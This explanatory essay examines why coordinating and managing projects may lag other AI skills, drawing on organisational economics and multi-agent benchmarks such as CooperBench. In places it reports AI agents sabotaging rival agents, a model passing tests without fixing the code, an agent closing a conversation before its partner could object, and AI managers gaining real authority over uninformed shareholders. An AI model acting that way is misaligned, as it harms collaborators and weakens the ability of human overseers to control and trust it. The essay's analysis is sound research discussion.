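# Why coordinating and managing projects may lag other capabilities in AI systems

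## What does managing a project involve, and what would count as a lag?

Project management is getting several workers to produce one result. AI systems have begun to do it, mostly directing other AI systems and in a few cases human staff. Several research groups have found that models that do a technical job well alone do worse when they must share the job, brief one another, or act for different people at once. Whether those findings show a general lag depends on what a manager does, whom the manager directs, and what "lag" means.

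### The manager's jobs

Suppose a small online shop wants to accept discount codes. It needs a database to store the codes, a payment service to calculate the reduced price, and a web page where customers can enter a code and see what they will pay. A competent programmer could write any one of these in an afternoon, but problems can arise when the parts are combined. If the web page takes 10% off a £100 order and passes £90 to the payment service, which then takes off another 10%, the customer pays £81. The shop loses £9 even though each part works as its author intended.

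A manager's job is to prevent this. The manager splits the release into parts, assigns each to a worker with the skill and time for it, and briefs the workers. For example, the worker on the payment service needs to know which part does the subtraction and in what format the database stores a percentage. The manager also tracks progress, since nobody can properly test the payment service before the database exists. When unforeseen conflicts come up, such as whether the discount applies before or after tax, the manager has to settle them. Finally, the manager combines the pieces and decides whether the release is done. Three reports of success are not enough to decide this, because all three workers would have reported success in the £81 case too.

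Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. Tasks that don't depend on each other need no coordination, so redrawing the shop's logo in the same week would add work to the project but almost no management. Malone and Crowston also matched kinds of dependency to ways of handling them. The payment service uses what the database produces, so the two programmers need a standard format and an agreed order of work. If both want the only test server, they can take turns, book slots or let the manager decide.

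A task graph shows these dependencies by drawing each task as a point, with an arrow to each task that must wait for it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of an AI manager on such a graph. The manager has to structure the work, assign it, monitor it, revise the plan when circumstances change, and keep the client informed. Delegation is handing part of a job to another agent or person, with the information needed to do it, and checking what comes back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes the transfer of authority and responsibility. For example, whoever gets the payment service needs either permission to change the tax rule or the name of someone who has that permission.

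### Agents, lead agents and subagents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog). The model reads the situation, calls a tool (to run some tests, for example), reads the output and chooses its next step. It repeats this until it judges the goal met or something stops it.

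At each step, a model can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window. Its instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its tools and its own earlier messages all have to fit in that window. To use a fact that is no longer there and that it didn't learn in training, the model has to look it up again.

A lead agent splits up a job, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. Each subagent works in its own context window and sends back a condensed report, which keeps the lead's window free for the overall plan. But the report may leave out details that other subagents need. Suppose the subagent working on the shop's web page writes code that subtracts the discount, but reports only that the discount field works. The lead agent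 cannot warn the payment subagent that the discount has already been subtracted. Anthropic describes the same weakness, noting that critical details are often lost after several handoffs.

Some systems instead keep workers running across many assignments, so that each builds up knowledge of its own part. These workers may make incompatible changes to the same file without noticing, and the coordinator has more trouble telling when the whole job is finished. Other systems give the agents a shared record of the project (a "shared state"), such as a task database or code repository, that every agent can read and update. Agents can then share findings without going through a lead, but they may duplicate work or keep answering one another's notes without reaching a conclusion.

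### Four settings

People use "multi-agent system" for at least four situations, and the manager's job differs between them.

One agent may direct copies of itself, which run on the same model and serve the same principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a very large case, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Copies have the same skills and the same assignment from above but not the same context, so the directing agent still has to brief them and track their work.

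When peers work toward a common goal, no one is in charge. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle when they must act as long-lived colleagues with no clear hierarchy. Running on the same model can make coordination harder. In one of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for their separate branches of the code.

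Coordination is a different problem when the agents have different principals. *Worse Together* (2026) gives the example of patients whose agents all make reservations through one booking system. Each agent can make sensible choices for its own patient and the overall schedule can still be poor. Tomašev and colleagues connect such cases to the principal-agent problem in economics, where the person who carries out a task has different motives from the person who delegated it. The shop would be in this position if its finance and marketing departments each sent their own agent to work on the release.

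Finally, an AI may direct people. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported on a San Francisco store where Claude manages the employees. The fired worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, the AI manager repeatedly warned the worker and recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey also notes that agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt, which matters because part of a manager's job is noticing things nobody has mentioned.

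Human staff also react to being managed. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers said that assignments from an AI were presumed correct, and they had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate an exception. A manager who hears fewer questions probably learns less about what is going wrong. For this reason, results from experiments with artificial staff transfer poorly to human staff. The human workers in the test environment of Masters and colleagues are simulated, so the results apply to managing software and only loosely to managing people.

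### Three meanings of "lag"

The narrowest meaning of a lag compares a team of agents with a single agent on the same work. The single agent's score is the solo baseline, and the coordination gap is that baseline minus the team's score. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this term in *CooperBench* for the shortfall they measured in pairs of coding agents. In an invented example, one agent delivers a working discount release in 60 of 100 attempts and a team of three does so in 45, so the gap is 15 points. A negative gap would mean the team helped. The comparison requires a job small enough for one agent to attempt, which rules out the projects for which people most want teams. It also leaves out speed, and a team with a lower score may still finish in half the time.

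A separate claim is that AI trails human managers. Testing it would require giving a human and an AI the same staff, brief and deadline. A coordination gap is not enough to establish the claim, because human teams also lose effort to meetings and misunderstandings, and agents that lose 15 points by working together may be losing fewer than people would. A team of agents might also beat its solo baseline under an AI lead and do better still under a human one. Masters and colleagues put GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in charge of 20 simulated workflows and compared three ways of choosing the manager's actions, but their results don't show how any of the three compares with a competent human. The San Francisco store doesn't provide that comparison either, because no human managed the same staff in the same weeks.

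"Lag" can also mean that coordination arrives later than other skills. Measuring that delay requires results from a series of models. If a team's score on some task rises steadily, the time it takes to reach today's solo baseline is roughly the gap between the two scores divided by the team's rate of improvement. A 15-point gap closes in three months at 5 points a month, but takes two and a half years at half a point a month. The size of the gap in one generation of models is therefore not enough to estimate the delay.

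An experiment by Anthropic gives partial evidence about when coordination develops. Swarms of agents, each running a different model, had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the common code) and closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and got its changes accepted. Coordination clearly improved from one generation to the next, but all the games were bad, and the experiment included no agent working alone and no human team for comparison. It therefore cannot show that coordination came later than the ability to build a good game alone, which these models also seem to lack.

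### Four explanations and their tests

Suppose three agents built the discount release and the customer did pay £81. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) give us a starting point for diagnosing the error. In *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, they argue that every organisation has to solve four problems: dividing the work into tasks, allocating the tasks, providing rewards and providing information. Rewards give members a reason to cooperate, and information lets them fit their actions together. The joint effort fails if either one does. An agent may have subtracted the discount twice because it lacked information or because it was pursuing a different goal. Its memory or training could also explain the error.

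Missing context is the simplest of the four explanations. The payment agent never learned that the web page had already taken off the 10%. One could test this explanation by giving the agents every fact and seeing whether the error goes away. Anthropic ran a similar test, in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models between 17% and 36%, while single agents with all the facts scored near 100%. But a single agent also has nobody to persuade, so a cleaner test would keep the group and give every member all the facts.

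If memory is the problem, the agents did agree on who subtracts the discount, but the agreement later dropped out of their context windows. The remedy to try would be a lasting record. Martin recounts that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed when agents lost track of the project's state, and that a platform with a shared graph of the open tasks solved the problem. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the store's AI manager had forgotten a policy it wrote. But a shared record both preserves what an agent knew and lets it see what the others know, so an experimenter who wants to isolate memory should first give each agent a private notebook and only afterwards a shared one.

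The third explanation is conflicting interests, meaning that the agents had enough information but different goals. Marketing's agent sought control of the displayed price, finance's agent sought control of the amount charged, and neither would give way. Aligning the agents' goals, or appointing a leader whose decision binds everyone, would test this explanation. Anthropic set three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Ignorance also played a part, since the agents at first mistook contradictory instructions for hostility. In the game experiment, the agents already shared a goal, and naming one of them chief executive made little difference, as one would expect if conflicting interests were not the obstacle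 there. But a leader also gains an overview of the project, so aligning the goals is the cleaner test.

Lack of training may explain why agents that have the facts, the record and a common goal still do not ask who subtracts the discount or check the combined result. Their training may have taught them to finish assignments but never to manage one. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained to manage projects with models that were not, ideally the same model before and after that training. Comparisons between products are weaker evidence. Masters and colleagues found that GPT-5, a model trained to reason, broke tasks down 14 times as often as the older GPT-4.1 and added 26 times as many dependency links, while GPT-4.1 relied on messages and status queries. But training in reasoning is different from training in management, and the two models also differ in many other ways.

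A failure can have more than one cause, which makes a negative result hard to interpret. If the payment agent lacks a fact and would also have reason to ignore it, supplying the fact changes nothing, and a researcher who stops there will wrongly conclude that context did not matter. The same goes for an agent that receives a complete project record but has never learned to consult one. To separate the causes, researchers have to remove the obstacles in combination as well as one at a time, while keeping the workload and the model fixed.

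## Why is coordination costly in any organisation?

Missing information and conflicting goals also undermine joint work in human firms. Economists and engineers have studied for decades how much time and money coordination takes and why firms have managers. Much of their reasoning is arithmetic about how people spend limited time, and some of it also applies to AI agents.

### Links and hubs

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, showed in *The Mythical Man-Month* how quickly coordination grows with team size. If every worker on a project must coordinate with every other, n workers have n(n−1)/2 links between them, because each has n−1 colleagues and each link is shared by two people. The three programmers adding discount codes to the online shop have 3 links, ten workers have 45, and a thousand have 499,500. If each link takes five minutes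 a week, each worker would spend 45 minutes a week keeping in touch in a team of ten, and 83 hours in a team of a thousand.

If 999 of those workers report to the remaining one, roughly as in the Fermat proof, only 999 links are left. Each of the 999 now spends five minutes a week on coordination, but the worker at the hub still needs 83 hours. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of AI organisations trained on a collective reward, notes that a tree of reporting lines limits the average number of links per agent, but a hub can still have too many. Early in training, the study's chief-executive agents typically had every specialist report to them directly. Later they hired lead developers, who built a first version of a game for the others to extend.

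Whether a single hub is the best design depends on how fast a manager's costs rise with the load. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a model of a production line in which managing a flow of work x costs x^α. If α is 1 or less, putting one manager over everybody costs least. If α is greater than 1, the best design has several layers, and every manager has the same limited number of subordinates. For example, with α = 2, one manager who handles 10 units of work costs 100, while two who handle 5 units each cost 50 in total. The 50 saved can help cover a third manager to coordinate the first two. For a lead agent, α is probably above 1 once reports from subagents start to crowd the plan out of its context window, but that is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it.

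### How many workers can one manager help?

Counting links gives all communication equal weight. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models communication as a way for workers to get help with problems they can't solve. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the unusual ones up to a specialist, so the firm doesn't have to teach everyone everything. This works well when it is hard to tell in advance who will know the answer to a given problem.

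Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version of this model that gives a simple formula for a manager's span of control. Suppose each job takes a worker one day, and workers can finish a share q of their jobs alone. They take the rest, 1−q, to the manager. Each question uses up a fraction h of the manager's day, whether or not the manager turns out to know the answer. With n workers, the questions take h × n × (1−q) of a day. The manager runs out of time when this reaches 1, so:

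n = 1 / (h(1−q))

If h = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the manager can help 50 workers. Ten of them get stuck each day, and answering ten questions at a tenth of a day each fills the manager's time. If q rises to 0.95, the span rises to 200, because it now takes 200 workers to produce ten questions a day. The span quadruples even though q rises by less than a fifth, because the span depends on how often workers get stuck, and that rate falls from 20% to 5%.

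This looks very promising for AI, since better models need less help. But the formula counts only the questions that workers ask. In the £81 case, none of the three programmers would have asked anything, so the manager could catch the error only by checking the combined work. Suppose such checks take an extra 0.05 of a day per worker. The span becomes 1/(h(1−q) + 0.05), with these results for h = 0.1:

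| Share of jobs workers finish alone | Span if the manager only answers questions | Span if the manager also checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 20 |

With checking, the span can never exceed 20, however good the workers are. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) derives a limit of the same form. In its model, AI reduces the routine cost of each link between a manager and a worker, but part of the cost, f, remains because some consequential decisions still need a person. The span therefore rises towards a limit of 1/f. Nobody knows how large f is in real firms. The paper cites a study of more than 3,100 public firms that cut layers of management after adopting AI, which suggests that the routine cost is falling but gives little indication of how far it will fall.

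### Shared rewards

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone does their best. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies what happens when workers would rather avoid effort and nobody can see who contributed what.

Suppose the three programmers split the shop's extra revenue equally. Each could spend another day on testing, which would add £90 to revenue, and would be willing to do so for anything over £40. The team would gain a net £50 from each extra day, but the programmer who does the work would receive only £30, so she doesn't do it. All three reason the same way, and together they forgo £150.

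Unequal shares don't solve the problem. For all three to be willing to do the testing, each would have to receive at least £40 of every extra £90, for a total of £120. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, attribute the problem to two conditions: pay can depend only on the team's total output, and the payments must add up to exactly that output.

Holmstrom solved this by dropping the second condition. Suppose an owner who does none of the programming promises to pay the programmers the full £270 if revenue reaches that amount, and to keep everything if it falls short. A programmer who skips her day of testing now saves £40 but loses her £90 share. The programmers couldn't credibly make this threat to themselves, because after a shortfall they would all prefer to share the remaining £180. Holmstrom concluded that running such schemes is an important job for a principal, and that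 firms with some separation between owners and workers have an advantage over partnerships.

The scheme works less well when luck matters. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that the result holds for risk-neutral workers but not generally for risk-averse ones. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, show that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output. Their analysis of US employment survey data fits this.

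### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. A boss can have the first without the second if she lacks information. If she knows the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever her subordinate recommends, because she would probably do worse by choosing at random.

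In their model, the principal investigates and learns the options with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before counting the cost of her own time, she can expect

E × B + (1−E) × e × αB.

Suppose B is £1,000, α is 0.6, the shop owner's E is 0.5 and her chief programmer's e is 0.8. She expects £740, and the programmer gets his way in 40% of cases. If she then takes on more projects, she has less time for this one and E falls to 0.1. The programmer has more reason to investigate because she will seldom overrule him, so e rises to, say, 0.95. Her formal authority hasn't changed, but she now expects £613 and he gets his way in about 86% of cases.

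Aghion and Tirole show that managers are more likely to rubber-stamp proposals when they supervise many people or must decide quickly, because they investigate each proposal less. But overload also helps to motivate subordinates, who stop looking for good projects if they expect to be overruled. In their model, the best organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because overload makes a manager's promise not to interfere believable.

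Authority also affects what people tell each other. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the principal's will withhold useful information, because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. This makes failures in teams of agents harder to diagnose. If a conflict of interest leads the shop's marketing agent not to tell the finance agent that it has already subtracted the discount, an observer will see only a missing fact. Supplying that fact would fix the error, but the marketing agent would still have reason to withhold the next one.

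### What changes when the workers are copies

Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in their survey *An Economy of AI Agents* that the usual obstacles to the growth of firms "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People pass on knowledge slowly and can share only part of what they know. Most people also dislike work, so someone has to monitor them. A developer could in principle train an AI agent that has no wish to shirk.

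Some costs fall when the workers are copies of one model. Hiring means renting more computing power. A human firm has to train every worker to raise q from 0.8 to 0.95, while a developer who improves a model improves all its copies at once. But Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that agents often fail to carry what they learn from one task to the next, even with a memory system.

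The free-rider problem also shrinks, because a copy doesn't weigh an extra day of testing against a day off, and because an operator can log every action an agent takes rather than seeing only the joint output. Lattimer and colleagues point out that people can also roll agents back, replay them and fork them. If the discount release fails, the operator could restore the project to its state on Tuesday, replace the payment agent and run the rest of the week again, which no employer can do with a human team.

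But an agent can work hard at the wrong thing. Hadfield and Koh compare the rewards that developers use in training to incomplete contracts, which cannot spell out what to do in every situation, and conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A model rewarded in training for passing tests may find a way to pass them without fixing the program. To its manager this would look much like shirking, and a log of the model's actions would help only if somebody had time to read it.

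Copying an agent does not remove the limit on attention, because each copy adds a context window without making any window larger. A fact that every copy needs may be in only one of those windows. Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts showed how much this can matter.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens any system of mutual checking. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss the same error one time in a thousand. If all three always miss the same errors, they still miss 10% together, and paying for the second and third reviews catches nothing more.

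Even different models make errors that are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed on their errors more. One pair, from two companies with no publicly stated connection between the models, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time on questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can undermine a majority vote. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. These were different models answering exam-style questions. I expect copies of a single model to make even more similar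 errors, although giving them different information or instructions might reduce the similarity.

### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that firms run entirely by AI would coordinate far better than human ones. He was writing about future systems that can do basically anything a human can, and he gave his description only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

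Patel's argument starts from the ability to copy AIs. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers with copies of itself. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one vision, with no private agendas. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would then absorb what all the copies learned. The models would exchange their internal representations directly instead of writing to each other, which would mean "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Successful teams and firms could also be copied whole. Because coordination inside the firm would be so easy, firms would grow much larger than they are now.

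The copying step in Patel's argument is strong on hiring and training but weaker on management, because the copies also have to coordinate. If each of 30,000 managers had to keep in touch with all the rest, they would have about 450 million links. If they all reported to mega-Sundar instead, and each wrote 500 words a day, it would receive 15 million words a day. More computing power would let it read them all, perhaps by dividing them among further copies, but then somebody has to combine what those copies found. So Patel's argument depends heavily on merging, which would let the centre absorb experience without reading reports about it. Today's agents mostly write to each other in text, and Anthropic's groups of four lost facts that way. Patel is forecasting later technology, so this doesn't refute him, but his forecast needs merging to work because copying alone won't solve the coordination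 problem. Patel himself suggests keeping some kind of bottleneck, because having to compress what you know into a short message can turn it into insight.

I also doubt that copying removes conflicts of interest. When Anthropic gave agents running on the same model rival versions of one job, the agents sabotaged each other. Their goals came from their assignments as well as their training. A firm that told one copy to maximise sales and another to cut refunds could get the same quarrels its departments have now, unless the copies prioritised the firm's overall aim over their own targets.

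A single vision is valuable when it is correct. If the original manager misjudges what customers want, 30,000 copies will make the same mistake, and there may be no colleague to object. Patel argues that the market will catch such mistakes, since a firm that loses touch with reality loses money. He accepts that internal planning needs this slower outside check, which is why he doesn't think one giant firm is inevitable. But losses arrive late, and the firm can't tell from them alone what it got wrong.

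Patel himself raises the most serious problem, which is that the AI managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the shareholders would keep formal authority, but the managers would have nearly all the real authority. Better coordination among the AI managers could therefore weaken the shareholders' control, because the managers could put more decisions before them each day, leaving them less time for each.

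Patel's prediction about firm size rests on Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying it on the market. But AI can lower both costs. Suppose a task costs 10 to coordinate inside the firm and 12 to buy outside. If AI cuts the first cost to 5 and the second to 4, the firm should now buy the task, even though coordinating it internally costs half as much as before. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues for roughly this outcome, with specialised agents competing for work through a shared protocol and large integrated firms losing their purpose. Its cost functions are assumed for convenience, so it shows that the opposite of Patel's prediction is possible, but not that it is likely. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that favours Patel. In it, keeping different capabilities in one firm becomes cheaper and the capabilities that markets need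 overlap more, and together these changes suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large ones.

### AI as worker and AI as manager

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model behind the span-of-control formula. In their model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems that person can solve. Computing power becomes AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and each agent is a perfect substitute for a human who knows as much. Firms have at most two layers, workers and the "solvers" who help them.

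In this model, no firm ever has an AI agent manage copies of itself. An AI solver can solve exactly the problems that an AI worker can solve, so a stuck worker gains nothing by asking. Yet developers build such teams all the time, and some of them work. The model doesn't account for this because its jobs are separate. Nobody divides a project or combines the parts, and there is no £81 error to catch, so there is hardly anything to coordinate in Malone and Crowston's sense. A lead agent knows no more than its copies, so if it is useful to them, it must be because it has a different view of the project.

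Mixed firms do better in the model, and who manages whom depends on how much the AI knows. "Basic" AI, which knows as much as people who used to be workers, takes over routine jobs, and the most knowledgeable humans supervise it. Some human workers become solvers. Those who remain workers become less productive because the best solvers are now busy helping AI. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banking, where junior analysts are growing more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that once involved the analysts.

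"Advanced" AI, which has the knowledge of former solvers, helps the least knowledgeable humans and pushes some human solvers back into routine work. Those who remain solvers supervise larger teams than before. In the paper's examples, each question takes half a unit of the solver's time, so one solver can supervise about 3.5 AI agents that each solve 42.5% of problems alone, or about 13 that each solve 85%. These figures again leave out the time spent checking work that the agents wrongly treat as finished.

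Ide and Talamàs also compare AI that can both do jobs and give advice with AI that can only give advice. Total output is higher when AI can do both, but the least knowledgeable people earn more when it can only advise, because it then helps them without competing for their jobs.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong that can be used to decide whether a person or an AI system should review a decision last. Each reviewer may correct an existing error or introduce a new one, and the reviewer with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second should go last. A person who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct decisions has a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 80% and spoils 10% has a ratio of 8, so the person should go last even though the AI catches more errors. Hadfield and Koh expect humans to hold the final position for now but don't consider this inevitable. If the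 AI spoiled only 4% of correct decisions, its ratio would be 20 and it should go last. But the ratio has to be measured on the work the AI will actually review. An AI that corrects 80% of human errors may correct far fewer of the errors made by its own copies. If it corrected 40% of those and still spoiled 4% of correct decisions, its ratio would be 10 and the person should go last.

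## How much do AI agents lose when they share a piece of work?

Several research groups have measured the coordination gap in teams of agents that share one goal. In the first large test, pairs of coding agents completed little more than half as many tasks as a single agent. Some later teams of agents have matched or outperformed a single agent, mostly when their designers gave them a leader, rules that were enforced, or a better order of work.

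### Two agents, one function

Khatua and colleagues built CooperBench from 12 open-source software libraries. Each of its 652 tasks consists of two features that programmers might plausibly want to add to the same library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that both features can work together. But the features usually overlap in the code, and in 77% of the tasks even the researchers' own separate solutions conflict.

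In one task, two agents must each add a setting to the "groupby" function in Jinja, a library that fills templates such as web pages with data. The function groups items that share a value. One agent's setting, "case_sensitive", controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The other's, "reverse", lists the groups in descending order. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code. The agents cannot open each other's copies, but they can message each other at any time.

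When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes. If the changes conflict, the program tries automatic repairs, the last of which uses a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The merged code must then pass both features' tests, which the agents never see. In the solo baseline, one agent receives both assignments.

The Jinja pair exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each agent would edit. Both settings had to go into the opening lines of the same function, so the second agent added both to its copy to prevent a clash. It then reported that case_sensitive was on by default, when it should have been off. The first agent had mentioned the correct value, but neither noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. One sentence giving the value and asking the partner to copy it would have prevented this.

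GPT-5 completed 315 of the 652 tasks (48%) alone and 183 (28%) when two agents shared the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 307 (47%) to 168 (26%). MiniMax-M2 completed fewer tasks alone and lost more, falling from 236 (36%) to 91 (14%). The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on the hardest tasks because a single agent usually fails those too.

On 46 of the tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Khatua and colleagues don't report how a single agent did on the same work, and if each extra agent also meant another feature to build, the heavier workload explains some of the fall.

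### Why messages did not raise success

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with messaging switched off. When the merging program made no repairs, GPT-5 pairs completed 20.4% of the tasks with messages and 13.9% without them. With automatic repairs, they completed 27.9% either way. The messages mostly prevented clashes that the merging program could have fixed anyway. Neither the messages nor the repairs did much to resolve disagreements over what the code should do.

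The researchers distinguish "spatial" coordination (who edits which lines) from "semantic" coordination (what the code should do). The agents were fairly good at the spatial kind. Of the pairs in which one agent stated a plan in its first message, 29% had a conflict, compared with 52% of the other pairs. But the £81 error in the discount release is semantic. The web page and the payment service are in different files, so the two changes would merge without conflict and the shop would still lose £9.

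A manual review of 50 failures suggests that missing context is only part of the explanation. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing and its partner acted as if it hadn't. Another 32% involved promises that an agent broke or that its partner had no way to check. Only 26% came from a failure to communicate, such as an unanswered question.

The experiment may have encouraged the agents to neglect how the code should behave. Its standard instructions told them to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges, but hardly mentioned agreeing on behaviour. The agents also had to trust each other's reports, whereas human programmers can normally look at a colleague's code. However, Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised the instructions in response to failures and report only marginal improvements.

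### How newer models score

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark. One agent passed 56% of the tasks and two peers passed 51%. The gap was 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. But the setup had changed along with the model, since the new pairs could read each other's code through Git, the standard tool for sharing versions of a program.

The loss also seems to depend on the software that runs the model. On a subset of about 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 agents working as peers in OpenAI's Codex scored 4 points below a single agent. In mini-swe-agent, a simpler program, they scored 14 points below, though the samples are small.

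Letting the agents see each other's code also caused a new failure. In 32% of the peer runs, the two agents kept copying from each other until their code was identical and contained only one of the two features.

Teams with a lead agent did better than a single agent, passing 61% or 62% of tasks. The lead wrote one feature, then added its partner's work to its own and tested the result. The two agents also shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes. On the smaller set, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks with both, 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. The median task took the team 4 minutes 23 seconds and the single agent 3 minutes 50 seconds, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after its partner had finished.

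*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6. Out of 47 tasks, one agent completed 26 and two agents working as peers completed 13. The researchers then tried a system in which agents propose working rules and software enforces the approved ones. Under a typical rule, no agent may change a shared part of the program without a current test result. Pairs using this system completed 28 tasks, which eliminated the loss, though their lead over a single agent is too small to mean much.

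| Model | Tasks | One agent | Two peers | Two agents with a lead or enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 652 | 48% | 28% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 652 | 47% | 26% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 636–652 | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |

The rows come from different set-ups, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. Broken tasks lower the scores of single agents as well as teams, so they probably didn't create the gap, but they make the percentages for the full benchmark a poor guide to absolute ability.

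### Puzzles that one agent can solve

A pair of agents might do worse than one because partial descriptions of a job are hard to combine, or because the two agents work together badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with 32 kinds of puzzle, nearly all of which are easy for a single agent. In one, the agents have to find a route through a maze. Each has a map with about half the squares hidden, but together the two maps show every square. Two copies of a model can exchange messages for up to 50 rounds before giving an answer, which is scored from 0 to 1.

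Across 11 models from seven providers, pairs scored 28% less than a single agent with the whole puzzle. The researchers also gave one agent both partial views and left it to combine them:

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and maps | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relations, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
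| Scheduling and logic | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On the route puzzles, scores fell by 0.05 points when one agent had to combine the two views, and by another 0.27 when the views were divided between two agents. Dividing the views accounted for at least 80% of the loss in every category. The models could do the reasoning but did it much less reliably with a partner.

The transcripts contain some basic mistakes. In one maze, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote out a combined map that marked one square as a wall. It then proposed a route through that square, declared the square open and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to object.

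Stronger models lost less when working in pairs. The weakest lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs. On the scheduling and logic puzzles, Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. GPT-5 lost much more, over 40%, on CooperBench, where the agents had to build something and could not see each other's work.

Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to name the source of every factual claim, ask their partner a specific question early on, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recompute a proposed answer before accepting it. On average, these instructions closed about 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 points. Conversations took fewer turns, but messages were longer.

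Because the models did not change, at least part of the loss must come from their default habits. They can question a partner and check an answer, but often don't unless told to. This fits the idea that they lack training in joint work. Missing context may also be a cause, since an agent that asks more questions also gets more facts. Conflicting interests are an unlikely cause, because both copies were working toward the same answer.

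The size of the effect is less certain. The average score rises by 0.08 in the main results but only from 0.40 to 0.44 in an appendix. The starting score of 0.40 is also well below the average for all 11 models, which suggests that the researchers tested the instructions mainly on weaker models. Better instructions also barely helped on CooperBench. A coding agent that cannot open its partner's files cannot check a claim the way a puzzle-solver can, by rereading the conversation.

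### Swarms that build a game

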